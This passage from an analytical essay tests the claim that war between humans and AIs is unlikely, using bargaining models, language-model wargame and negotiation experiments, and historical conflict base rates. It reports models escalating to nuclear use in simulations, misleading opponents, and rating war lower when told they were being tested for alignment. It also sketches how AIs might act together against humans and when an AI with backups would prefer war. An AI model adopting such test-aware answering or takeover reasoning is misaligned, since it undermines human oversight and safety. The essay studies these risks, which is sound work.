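| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 97% |

If winning is all that counts, launching is never a mistake here, so the models that launched most often may have followed their instructions most exactly. The effect of language is harder to reconcile with rationality, because a party with settled aims would not change its mind about a nuclear strike based on the language it reasoned in. When Claude Sonnet was given an English prompt and was already winning, it launched in 93% of runs if told to reason in English and in 37% if told to reason in Japanese.

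Models also give inconsistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varying the country and the framing. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers. All five answers matched for only 43% of these questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts but not on others.

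Part of this variation comes from a setting designed to add randomness to a model's answers. Randomising can also be rational, as it is for the attacker in Acharya and Grillo's game. But a model asked for advice in a fixed scenario has little reason to randomise between a nuclear threat and something milder.

Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the briefings and options that groups of students had used in four crisis simulations. The models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round. The students escalated too, and ended up in the middle of the models' range.

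Bargaining also depends on which factors influence a model's decision to fight. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) collected 64,000 answers from GPT-4o-mini about whether to order a military intervention. Its average willingness was 35 out of 100. A high chance of victory raised the score by 23 points and strong domestic support by 26, while heavy military losses, civilian deaths and economic damage each lowered it by much less. A party that gives its own losses little weight has less reason to avoid war. The same two factors also mattered most for the other models, with one exception, but average willingness ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so AIs can hardly be treated as a single type of opponent.

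In some cases, Chupilkin also told the model that its window of opportunity was closing. This had a clear effect in only two of the five scenarios, although a declining party that looked ahead would take it seriously. In every game about a change in power, Payne's models did argue for acting before the balance shifted, but one of the briefings had told them the opportunity might not return.

### Language models as negotiators

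Experiments on negotiation are closer to the bargaining model, because both sides gain from a deal. The standard for rational behaviour can be demanding. For example, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines supply-chain bargaining, where theory predicts that rational agents with private information will agree within two rounds whenever there is something to gain.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compares people with several small OpenAI models in a sale where the seller will accept no less than $225,000. Human pairs settled at about $230,000, the middle of the range that suited both sides. Two of the models settled near $225,000 whether they were buying or selling, so they did poorly as sellers. Some models also revealed their lowest acceptable price early when selling, against their instructions.

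Revealing the lowest price it would accept costs a seller money, but in a dispute between states the same mistake would make war less likely, because the opponent would no longer have to gamble on which terms the other side would accept. A model that negotiated better would keep this information private, which would bring back the risk of miscalculation. Today's models may therefore be safer opponents in this respect than later models that negotiate better.

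But a skilled negotiator need not be tough. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which entrants wrote instructions for AI agents that then negotiated with each other. Warmth was crucial to success. Dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they made, but dominance had no significant effect on other outcomes. GPT-5.4's generous offers to people in the Osaka experiment are consistent with these findings. Together, the results suggest that a capable AI could benefit from being pleasant, at least where it has to reach agreements to get anything.

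### What role-play can show

The models in these experiments pursued aims someone else had written for them. Payne gave each leader a biography, a temperament and a nuclear doctrine. One of the two was "unpredictable", with a high tolerance for risk, so it is less striking that Gemini described its unpredictability as a tool when playing that leader. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it is evidence only about how each one plays a leader in a game.

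How a model understands its task can completely change its answer. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as part of a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which uses a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more after a prompt that primed them with coercion.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, had 20 models rate how willing they were to start a war in 32 situations, for a total of 12,800 judgments. The average rating was 20.7 out of 100. When the prompt began with a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model became less willing. Without that sentence, the chance of success was the strongest influence on 17 of the models. With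 it, civilian deaths became the strongest influence on 12. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were being deceptive, but anyone who saw only the answers given with the added sentence would have underestimated how willing the models were to start a war without it.

Role-play is better evidence of what models can do. Payne's models predicted their opponents' moves, managed their reputations and misled each other. When Claude chose low-level actions, it did what it had announced 84% of the time, but in the middle of the scale, where nuclear options begin, it went further than announced 70% of the time. A system with its own aims could use these skills in a real dispute. We can't learn from the games what such a system would want, or how it would value its own losses, because the models gained and lost nothing by playing.

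The experiments are also more directly relevant to a different case, in which a government lets a model advise it or decide for it, because the model then does pursue aims that other people have given it. The models' inconsistency is worrying in itself in that case. It is also a reason not to assume that an AI would be more rational merely because it is an AI. But a system able to plan and fight on the scale of a state would presumably need steadier aims than these models show, so the evidence against Barnett's premise is stronger for current models than for the AIs he had in mind.

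### An AI that loses little by fighting

A state that goes to war loses people it can't replace, whereas an AI that keeps copies of itself in many places could lose a whole data centre and restore everything that had been running there. Suppose the AI reasons perfectly and loses nothing from war, while the humans still lose 0.1. The limit on the sum of the two sides' estimates then falls from 1.2 to 1.1.

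This is enough to reverse the result in one of the cases that best support Barnett. When two evenly matched states each put their own chance of winning at 0.65, replacing one of them with a party that estimates its chances accurately lowered the sum of the estimates from 1.30 to 1.15 and made peace possible. But if that party loses nothing by fighting, it insists on at least 0.50 of the prize, and the humans still insist on 0.55. These demands add up to more than the whole prize, so the two sides go to war.

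The next table extends the comparison to errors of different sizes. It gives the chance that no deal exists when human errors are independent and average zero, and war costs each human state 0.1.

| Typical human error | Two human states | Human state and accurate AI, same costs | Human state and accurate AI with no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 17% | 9% | 25% |
| 0.10 | 8% | 2% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | Under 0.01% | 2% |

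In every row, the AI's lower cost of war raises the risk by more than its accuracy reduces it. In this model, replacement reduces the risk only if the total cost of war stays above about 71% of its old level, whatever the size of the errors. Here that means a total of 0.141, so the AI's own cost must be at least 0.041. If human errors are partly shared, accuracy helps less and the AI's cost must be higher still.

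An AI that would lose little in a war is also more willing to gamble when it doesn't know how strong the humans are. In the earlier example, where the opponent's chance of winning was either 0.75 or 0.25, a party that would lose 0.1 makes the risky low offer if it is less than 71% sure that the opponent is strong. A party that would lose nothing makes the same offer if it is less than 83% sure.

It is an extreme assumption that an AI would lose nothing at all in a war. Backup copies preserve its memory and aims, but not its chips, power stations or factories, and a war over computing power could destroy much of what the AI hoped to win. Some AIs might also care about losing a particular running copy. Human leaders, too, sometimes lose very little in the wars they start. The comparison depends on whether the AI would lose less than the particular government it replaces, and backups are a reason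 to expect that it would.

### Speed

Wars between humans and AIs might also move faster than human governments can follow. Payne cites a warning from Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, that algorithms could outpace human deliberation. He also cites James Johnson, who fears that shorter decision times and opaque reasoning could undermine the careful signals that help keep nuclear peace. In negotiations, the slower side can set the pace because the faster side has to wait for its answer, but the slower side can't do this once an attack has begun.

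The danger depends on who has the advantage of striking first. Suppose that humans and an AI are evenly matched, and that war would cost each side 0.1 of what is at stake. The AI acts so fast that it wins 65% of the time if it strikes first, while the humans get no advantage from striking first. The AI then expects 0.55 from attacking and the humans expect 0.40, so both sides still do better with a deal that gives the AI between 0.55 and 0.60. The AI's speed improves its terms and narrows the range of acceptable deals from 0.20 to 0.05.

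If the humans respond by giving control of their weapons to equally fast machines, they may gain the same advantage from striking first. No division would then satisfy both sides, as in Fearon's analysis of first strikes. Trying to catch up can therefore be more dangerous than the original gap. The humans might do better to protect their forces well enough that the AI would gain little from a first strike, though this may be difficult if the attack comes through computer networks.

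Payne's deadlines are a different kind of time pressure, because they limit the number of turns rather than the time a model has for reasoning. But GPT-5.2's sudden shift toward escalation suggests that a system that seems safe in a slow crisis may behave very differently in one that is about to end.

### When one side is far stronger

An AI could also lose little in a war because humans can hardly hurt it. Goldstein leaves this case out of his analysis. He focuses on AIs that could mount cyber, drone or biological attacks but would still face hard choices about how to deal with humans.

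The model can fail when one side has little to gain from avoiding war. Suppose the AI would win 99% of the time and lose only 0.001 of the prize's value by fighting. It expects 0.989 from a war, so it would leave the humans at most 0.011. A bargaining range still exists if negotiating and enforcing an agreement takes nothing from either side. But if the AI would lose 0.02 that way, it would get at most 0.98 from peace, even if the humans accepted nothing, so it would rather fight.

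This can happen even if both sides reason well. More rational humans could not prevent it by correcting their estimates, and a less rational AI might be safer if it kept negotiating out of habit. Barnett's comparison is therefore most useful for the period in which both sides can do each other serious harm, which might be short if AI power grows quickly.

### Whether the sides would be human and AI at all

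Barnett added in passing that a war would probably not divide cleanly into humans on one side and AIs on the other. That would require AIs to act together against people, and many of them might have little in common beyond not being human. They could have different aims, work for rival companies or depend on different governments.

Goldstein describes how AIs might still act together. They could start by striking at companies that employ them, then pool money for research that benefits AIs, and later pay for a common police force. A force strong enough to hold off a small state could also collect taxes. Online polls and digital currencies would let AIs make decisions and share resources without a human government. Large AI corporations might reach the same position in another way.

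AIs might not need a government of their own to fight a war against humans. Goldstein points out that most wars today are civil wars, and suggests that AIs and humans could fight the way two ethnic groups in one country do, especially if the law treats AIs as slaves. Loosely organised AIs could wage a guerrilla war, and if they won in a weak state, they could end up controlling it. Each of these paths requires AIs to see more reason to side with one another than with the humans they work for.

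Both sides in a war might consist of humans and AIs. Two human states that each rely on good AI advisers are closer to a pair of rational parties than to a mixed pair. Their estimates might also agree more closely if the advisers come from the same developer, because the advisers would share many errors. Payne's games are a reason not to rely on this. When Claude played against a copy of itself, nuclear weapons were used by the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for the full 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Neither pair was peaceful despite reasoning alike, and the difference between the pairs seems to lie in what each model was willing to do.

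Two human states could also form a mixed pair, if one followed a well-calibrated AI and the other trusted its generals. Of the cases likely to happen, this is the closest to pure replacement. The state that adopted the AI would keep its people, cities, weapons and, if the AI was faithful, its aims, so it would have as much to lose from war as before. Barnett's premise fits this case much better than it fits a war between humans and machines.

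AIs that sided with humans could also help them judge a hostile AI's strength, making up for the humans' inexperience with such an opponent. The humans would still have to decide which AIs to believe. AIs on opposite sides might also find it easier to reach an agreement with each other than with the people they represented, and could share the gains between themselves. Peace between the two sides would then depend partly on how well each government could supervise its own negotiators.

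## How often human groups fight, and what that says about a new opponent

Barnett supports his claim that war is not the default among humans by noting that most people, at any given time, are not fighting or in a war zone. But his conclusion is about parties in dispute, not individuals, so it also depends on how often such parties fight and how long they will face each other.

### Conflicts and deaths in 2025

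The most widely used counts of armed conflict come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program at Uppsala University, whose records begin in 1946. *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts in 2025 with a state on at least one side, more than in any earlier year on record. Thirteen of them caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, the programme's threshold for a war. Eight of the 65 were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023.

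About 244,600 people died in organised violence that year, or roughly 3 in every 100,000 people worldwide. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, attributes about 153,000 of these deaths to conflicts involving states, 76,500 to one-sided attacks on civilians, mainly in Sudan, and 14,500 to fighting between non-state groups such as drug cartels. The war between Russia and Ukraine alone killed at least 94,700 people.

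The world has become more violent since Barnett wrote in April 2024. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) puts the death toll for 2024 at 188,000, and finds that every year since 2013 has been more violent than almost all the years between the end of the Cold War and 2013.

Barnett's own measure looks less reassuring too. *Raleigh Report* (Raleigh, 2025) estimates that 17% of the world's population was exposed to conflict in the year to mid-November 2025. Raleigh heads ACLED, which records individual events of political violence. PRIO found that almost one in five women lived within 50 kilometres of a deadly conflict event in 2025. For children the figure was 20.7% in 2024, about twice the share in the mid-1990s, according to *Children affected by armed conflict, 1990–2024* (Østby and Rustad, 2025).

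About one person in six lives within 50 kilometres of a deadly event. Most of them are not fighting, and many never see any violence, so Barnett's statement is still true. But one in six is a large minority, and the share can double within a generation.

### Why the measures disagree

Other measures make war look either much rarer or much more common.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| People exposed to conflict, 2025 | 17% |
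| Pairs of states in armed conflict with each other, 2025 | 0.04% |
| Pairs of neighbouring states in armed conflict, 2025 | 1.7% |
| Neighbouring ethnic groups in Africa in violent conflict, per year, 1960–79 | 0.05% |
| International crises since 1945 that became full-scale wars | 17% |
| Militarised disputes that became wars, in the worst decade | Nearly 25% |

The figures for pairs of states are rough calculations from the Uppsala count. About 195 states make about 18,900 pairs, so eight conflicts amount to one pair in 2,400. Most of those pairs could hardly fight. Paraguay and Laos, for example, share no border, have no quarrel and could not get an army to each other. Only about 300 pairs share a land border, and at least five of the eight conflicts were between neighbours: Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, and Israel and Syria.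 The rate among neighbours is therefore at least about one pair in 60, or forty times the rate for all pairs. The count includes armed conflicts of any size, and most of the eight fall well short of a war.

In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, Fearon and Laitin (1996) argue that journalists and scholars give a false impression of ethnic conflict by writing mostly about the groups that fight. They compared cases of violence in Africa with all the neighbouring groups that could have fought, and found about one case a year for every 2,000 pairs. Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* similarly argues that analysts will misjudge their rivals if they study only the disputes that states fight over and ignore those they settle.

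The last two rows cover only pairs that are already in a crisis or dispute. *Revenge of the Experts*, from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, uses a database of international crises that excludes hostile speeches and border incidents that did not escalate. Since 1945, about a quarter of these crises have involved no violence, a third minor clashes, another quarter serious clashes and 17% full-scale war. The online chapter *Uncertainty* looks at militarised disputes, a broader class that includes threats and displays of force. It reports that nearly a quarter of them became wars in the decade with the highest share, and far fewer in many other decades.

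These figures are compatible. If two rivals have a serious crisis about once every 34 years and 17% of crises become wars, their yearly risk of war is about 0.5%. The low figures are low mostly because serious crises are rare, while the high ones mostly reflect how often such a crisis leads to war. Barnett's argument concerns AIs that have goals in conflict with human goals and are strong enough to contest the outcome. We don't know how often such AIs and humans would have a crisis, but they would be more like rivals such as India and Pakistan than like Paraguay and Laos.

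Trends also depend on the measure. Between 1870 and 2001, the number of military disputes between pairs of states rose by about 2% a year, but the number of states grew too. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of states, so ten times as many states make about a hundred times as many pairs. Total disputes can therefore rise even as each pair becomes more peaceful.

### From a yearly rate to the chance of a war

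A small yearly risk adds up. If two parties have a 0.5% chance of going to war each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in 50 years is

1 − 0.995<sup>50</sup> ≈ 22%

In any given year, humans and AIs would almost certainly be at peace. Barnett puts the chance of a war between them at more than 10%, which, spread over about 50 years, is a yearly risk of roughly 0.2% or more. A yearly risk of about 1.4% over the same period would make war more likely than not, contradicting his claim that war is not the default.

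The calculation assumes that every pair faces the same risk. If the average of 0.5% instead comes from one pair in ten with a yearly risk of 5%, while the other nine never fight, only about 9% of all pairs have a war within 50 years, but each hostile pair has a 92% chance of one. For a new opponent, the average therefore matters less than which kind of pair the two sides form.

Barnett's measure also mixes how often wars start with how long they last. If the whole world fought one six-year war each century and was otherwise at peace, people would spend 94% of their time at peace, but almost everyone who lived to old age would go through a world war.

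The average share of people at war is least useful for a single conflict that involves all of humanity. Suppose 5% of people are at war in an average year. If the world has a thousand small, unrelated disputes, the share will be close to 5% every year, and a person who is at peace today can infer that most disputes are quiet. If a single dispute involves everyone, the share is 100% in one year out of 20 and zero in the rest, so peace today shows only that this is not a war year.

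Barnett doubts that a war would divide humans from AIs so cleanly. If he is right, there would be many smaller disputes, which would make his measure more informative, but an AI would also have many possible opponents. At the average rate for 2025, a party that could come into conflict with each of 195 states would have about an 8% chance of at least one armed conflict in a year. That is no higher than the chance for an average state, and most such conflicts would be small.

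More parties can also make bargains less stable. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, describe three equally strong countries, any two of which can defeat the third with few losses. However they divide the world's resources, at least one country has a third or more, and the other two gain by attacking it and sharing what it had. So no division is stable, even if all three are rational, fully informed and able to enforce agreements. An AI that joined a world of rival states might upset a balance between them even if it had no quarrel with any of them.

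### Has war declined?

Barnett is very unsure what explains the present "relative peace". Scholars do not even agree that war has become less likely.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist, made the best-known case for a decline in war in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Before the twentieth century, great powers fought each other about twice a century on average, but their armies have not met in a war since the Korean War, which set American soldiers against Chinese soldiers and ended in 1953. Pinker and others attribute the decline to lasting changes in how states behave.

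The sceptics reply that luck could produce the same run of peace. If the risk of a great-power war is still 2% a year, the chance of 73 years without one is 23%. A statistician who requires that chance to fall below 5% before ruling out luck would have to wait for 148 years without such a war. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, reached a similar conclusion from a more careful model of the sizes and dates of interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. In 2018 he estimated that the postwar peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

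A longer peace might not settle the matter, because wars vary so much in size. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb argue that war deaths follow a very heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few enormous wars account for most of the dead. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found the same in *Only the Dead* (2019). He estimated that about one war in 100 reaches 10 million battle deaths, roughly the toll of the First World War, and about one in 200 reaches 30 million.

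On these figures, a war three times as deadly is only half as likely, so the larger wars add one and a half times as much to expected deaths. If the pattern continues, each further tripling adds more again, and the average death toll per war is limited only by the number of people alive. In that case, a few quiet decades are almost no evidence about the long-run toll. At roughly the historical rate of 50 wars a century, there would be a 39% chance per century of at least one war as large as the First World War.

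The largest figures depend on extending the curve beyond any war that has happened. Distributions of this kind often fall faster at the far end than a simple power law predicts. The possible death toll also depends on who is fighting. A border dispute between Belize and Guatemala, for example, cannot kill 30 million people.

Braumoeller also tested whether wars have become less frequent. He divided the number of disputes in which both sides used force by the number of pairs of states close enough or powerful enough to fight, and looked for years in which this rate changed more than chance would explain. He found that the Cold War was more violent on this measure than any other period since 1800 except the two world wars. The rate fell around the end of the twentieth century, but only to about the level of the late 1800s.

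This test has a serious weakness in its early years. The standard dataset begins in 1816 with only 23 states, nearly all of them European, because before 1920 it counts only states that had diplomatic missions with Britain and France. A dataset with looser criteria counts 135 states at the time. Europe was also entering an unusually quiet period after the Napoleonic Wars. Braumoeller was therefore comparing a small, mostly European and unusually peaceful group of states in the nineteenth century with the whole world in the twentieth, which could hide a real decline.

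Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel used a different database, Project Mars, which covers conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. They found that wars began much less often after 1950. The evidence for this drop remained strong when they counted only wars with more than the median number of soldiers killed, and became stronger when they measured deaths relative to world population. Their data end before the recent rise in conflicts between states.

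The two sides contradict each other less than it seems. Clauset's result means that the data cannot rule out a constant risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is constant. Suppose one hypothesis is that the yearly risk of a great-power war has stayed at 2%, and another is that it fell to 0.4% after 1945. The chance of 73 years without one is 23% under the first hypothesis and 75% under the second, so the long peace is about three times as likely if the risk fell. Someone who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 77% confident that the risk fell, and should still expect a 29% chance of a great-power war in the next 50 years.

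The dispute mainly affects Barnett's absolute claim. If the recent peace is partly luck, the human baseline is higher than it looks, and war with an AI could be quite likely even if it were no more likely than war between human powers. The comparison between human and AI opponents does not depend on whether the baseline has fallen, but if it has, the reasons matter because they might not apply to an AI.

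### Barnett's reasons for the present peace

Barnett suggests several changes that might have made people less warlike since 1500. They are richer and so have more to lose. Their economies depend more on long-distance trade. They are older on average, and old people commit less violence. Women can now vote, and may be less likely than men to support hawkish politicians. He puts little confidence in any of these, and offers them to show that growing empathy is not the only possible explanation.

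Higher wealth deters war only if it raises the damage faster than it raises the value of winning. A richer country loses more in a war, but it is also worth more to a conqueror. The bargaining model measures the costs of war relative to the value of what is being fought over, so if both double, the bargaining range stays the same width. Modern wealth may still favour peace between states because much of it consists of skills and organisation, which an invader tends to destroy. An AI might want power stations, land and chip factories but have little use for human skills. Human wealth would then give humans a reason to avoid war without making conquest any less attractive to the AI.

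There is better evidence that trade reduces the risk of war. John Oneal and Bruce Russett estimated that moving a pair of states from the 10th to the 90th percentile of economic interdependence reduces their risk of a fatal dispute by 32%. If the same reduction applied to a yearly war risk of 0.5%, the chance of war over 50 years would fall from 22% to 16%. This reduction is useful but too small to explain a long peace by itself, and trade was at a record high just before the First World War. The effect of trade is also hard to separate from the effects of wealth, democracy and membership of international organisations, because they tend to go together.

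Humans and AIs might trade far more than any two states do, since AI systems could run much of the economy humans depend on. But as with Salib and Goldstein's proposal, trade would prevent war only while both sides gained enough from it.

An ageing population and women's votes would still restrain a human government if its rival were an AI. The AI has no electorate and no age in the relevant sense, so any similar restraint on it would have to come from its developers or its own aims.

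Barnett could reply that half of the restraint remains, because one side is still human, and that the AI may have other reasons for caution. How much this matters depends on which side is more likely to start a war. Suppose each of two human states has a 0.25% chance per year of attacking the other, so the chance of war is about 0.5% per year. If an AI that never attacks replaces one of them, the chance of war in 50 years falls from 22% to about 12%. If the AI is four times as likely to attack as the state it replaced, the chance rises to about 47%. Evidence about ageing electorates doesn't show which case is more likely.

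Barnett's list leaves out nuclear weapons because he was explaining a change since 1500 that began long before 1945. Many scholars would call them the main reason great powers have not fought each other since the Korean War. Nuclear-armed states can still go to war, as India and Pakistan did on a small scale in 1999. Nuclear deterrence would also be weaker against an AI that could keep copies of itself out of reach.

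### Which past conflicts are comparable?

A base rate is useful only if the new case is similar to the past cases it came from. The figures below show how much the estimate depends on which past cases are used. They convert yearly rates into a chance over 50 years, assuming the risk is the same every year and independent across years.

| Class of cases | What happened | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
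| All pairs of states | 8 armed conflicts in 2025 | 2% |
| Neighbouring states | At least 5 armed conflicts in 2025 | 57% |
| Countries at risk of civil war | About 127 civil wars, 1945–1999 | About 50% |
| Rising and ruling powers | War in 12 of 16 cases | 75% per case |
| First contact between very unequal societies | No agreed list of cases | Unknown |

The rows measure different things. The figures for states count small clashes and come from a record year. In 2023 there were only two conflicts between states, so the figure for neighbours would have been at most 28%. Some neighbours also fight repeatedly while most never do, so the true share of neighbours that would fight within 50 years is lower than the figure in the table.

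Civil wars resemble a human–AI conflict because both sides live in the same territory and economy, and neither can withdraw behind a border. In a 2003 study, Fearon and Laitin counted about 127 civil wars that killed at least 1,000 people in 161 countries between 1945 and 1999, an average of about 1.4% per country per year. They counted 25 wars between states in the same period, and estimated that the civil wars killed about five times as many people.

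The civil war rate looks high partly because a country contains many groups, any of which might rebel. In earlier work on neighbouring ethnic groups, Fearon and Laitin found a yearly rate of violence nearly thirty times lower. An AI spread through a country's economy might be like one group among many, in which case the lower rate would be the better guide. If the AI were already organised and wanted control of the state, it would be more like a group about to rebel, and even the civil war rate would be too low.

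Rising and declining powers seem a natural comparison if AI capabilities grow quickly, because a shift in power gives the declining side a reason to attack early. In *Destined for War* (2017), Graham Allison identified 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war. If each rivalry lasted about 50 years, the yearly risk of war would be about 2.7%.

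Allison's list is short, so reclassifying or removing two or three cases would change the rate considerably. The choice of cases also depends on his judgment. A rise that alarmed nobody is easy to leave out, so the selection favours dangerous cases. Critics also dispute whether some of the cases fit the description. Japan in 1941, for example, had a far smaller economy than the United States and was not about to overtake it. Both of the cases from after 1945, the Soviet challenge to the United States and the rise of reunified Germany, ended without a war.

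**First contact** between human societies matches the novelty of an encounter with AI. The two societies have no shared institutions or history and know little about each other's strength, and one has technology that the other can't match. The British settlement of Tasmania, which Assadi discusses, is one of the darkest examples. But historians have no agreed list of first contacts for calculating a rate of war, and conquests leave far more records than uneventful visits do. Even a low rate would be little comfort, because many peoples lost their land through treaties that the stronger side later broke, or lost most of their population to disease before any major battle.

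AI also differs from the newcomers in these histories. European settlers arrived with their own sources of food, weapons and reinforcements, whereas an AI would at first depend on human power grids and factories. Having learned from human writing, it would also know human society better than explorers knew the peoples they met. Humans might know much less about the AI, which would make their estimates of its strength unreliable, as Wei Dai argued.

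Spolaore and Wacziarg found that states are more prone to war with each other when their populations share more ancestry, even after allowing for geographic distance. This suggests that an AI's strangeness would not in itself make war more likely. One explanation for the finding is that similar peoples want the same things. An AI could be very unlike humans in every other respect and still want the same electricity, minerals and land, so the risk of war depends more on what it competes for than on how alien it is.

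None of the classes fits well enough to use alone. The figure for all pairs of states is too low for an opponent with conflicting goals and global reach, and Allison's is probably too high because of how he chose the cases. Most of the classes that involve real contact and something worth fighting over suggest a substantial chance of war over several decades. That chance is worrying, but it is uncertain enough that Barnett could be right that war is not the most likely outcome.

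### Does peace belong to a party or to a pair?

All of these figures come from conflicts between human parties, and in Barnett's argument only one party changes. Improving one party should make any pair somewhat safer if a peaceful party is peaceful in every relationship, but it may achieve nothing if peace depends on both parties having the right quality.

Relations between democracies are the best-known test. R. J. Rummel, a political scientist, counted 353 pairs of opposing states in the wars from 1816 to 1991. Neither state was a democracy in 198 pairs, one was in 155, and no pair consisted of two democracies.

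Mixed pairs account for fewer wars than pairs of non-democracies, but that may be because there were fewer mixed pairs. Suppose that a fraction *d* of states are democracies and that any two states are equally likely to form a pair. Then there are 2*d*/(1 − *d*) mixed pairs for each pair of non-democracies. The table applies this ratio to Rummel's counts.

| Share of states that are democracies | War rate of mixed pairs, relative to pairs of non-democracies | Pairs of democracies expected at war at the non-democratic rate |
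|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 times | 12 |
| 28% | Equal | 30 |
| 40% | 0.6 times | 88 |

Suppose each democracy in a pair reduced the risk of fighting by the same factor. If two democracies fought a tenth as often as two non-democracies, mixed pairs would then fight about a third as often as two non-democracies. In every row of the table, mixed pairs fight much more than that. With a low share of democracies, which is realistic for the nineteenth century, they may even fight more often than two non-democracies. The peace between democracies therefore seems to depend on both states being democratic.

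The calculation is crude. The share of democracies changed greatly over the period, and states do not meet at random. Rummel also counted every opposing pair separately, so a world war with many participants adds dozens of cases that are not independent. After 1945, most democracies were allies against the Soviet Union, and that alliance, rather than democracy, might explain why they did not fight each other. But these objections mostly concern peace between democracies, and they give little reason to think that having one democracy in a pair is enough to keep it at peace.

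Jackson and Morelli review several explanations, the most important of which is about leaders' incentives. Leaders who gain more from a war and suffer less from it than the average citizen may choose to fight even when a deal is available. Elections make such leaders less common. If the leaders on both sides share their people's interests, and agreements can hold, there is no war. A biased leader on either side makes war possible, so one democracy can't secure the peace alone.

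According to work by Conconi and colleagues, which Jackson and Morelli describe, the peace between democracies holds when their leaders face re-election, but leaders in their last permitted term can behave much like autocrats. Peace therefore seems to depend on the leader's current incentives rather than the type of state. Elections can also make war more likely, since a leader who expects to be voted out may start a war in the hope of showing competence.

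Voters may also help by making threats more reliable. Fearon suggested in 1997 that a democratic leader who bluffs and then backs down suffers more politically at home than an autocrat would. If so, a democracy's threats are better evidence of what it will do, and its opponent has less need to gamble. This also helps when a democracy faces an autocracy, but only the autocrat is better informed, because the democracy learns little from the autocrat's threats.

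Democracy is only an analogy for rationality, since a democratic government can reason badly. But if rationality works in the same way, the risk of war would stay about the same if only one party were rational, which is compatible with Barnett's comparative claim.

An AI acting for itself would differ from a democracy in one way that lowers the risk of war and another that raises it. It would have no separate leader who gained from a war while others bore the losses, so only the human side would have the problem that Jackson and Morelli consider most important. But the AI would also have no voters to punish a bluff, so humans would learn less from its threats than from a democracy's, unless it found some other way to make lying harmful to itself.
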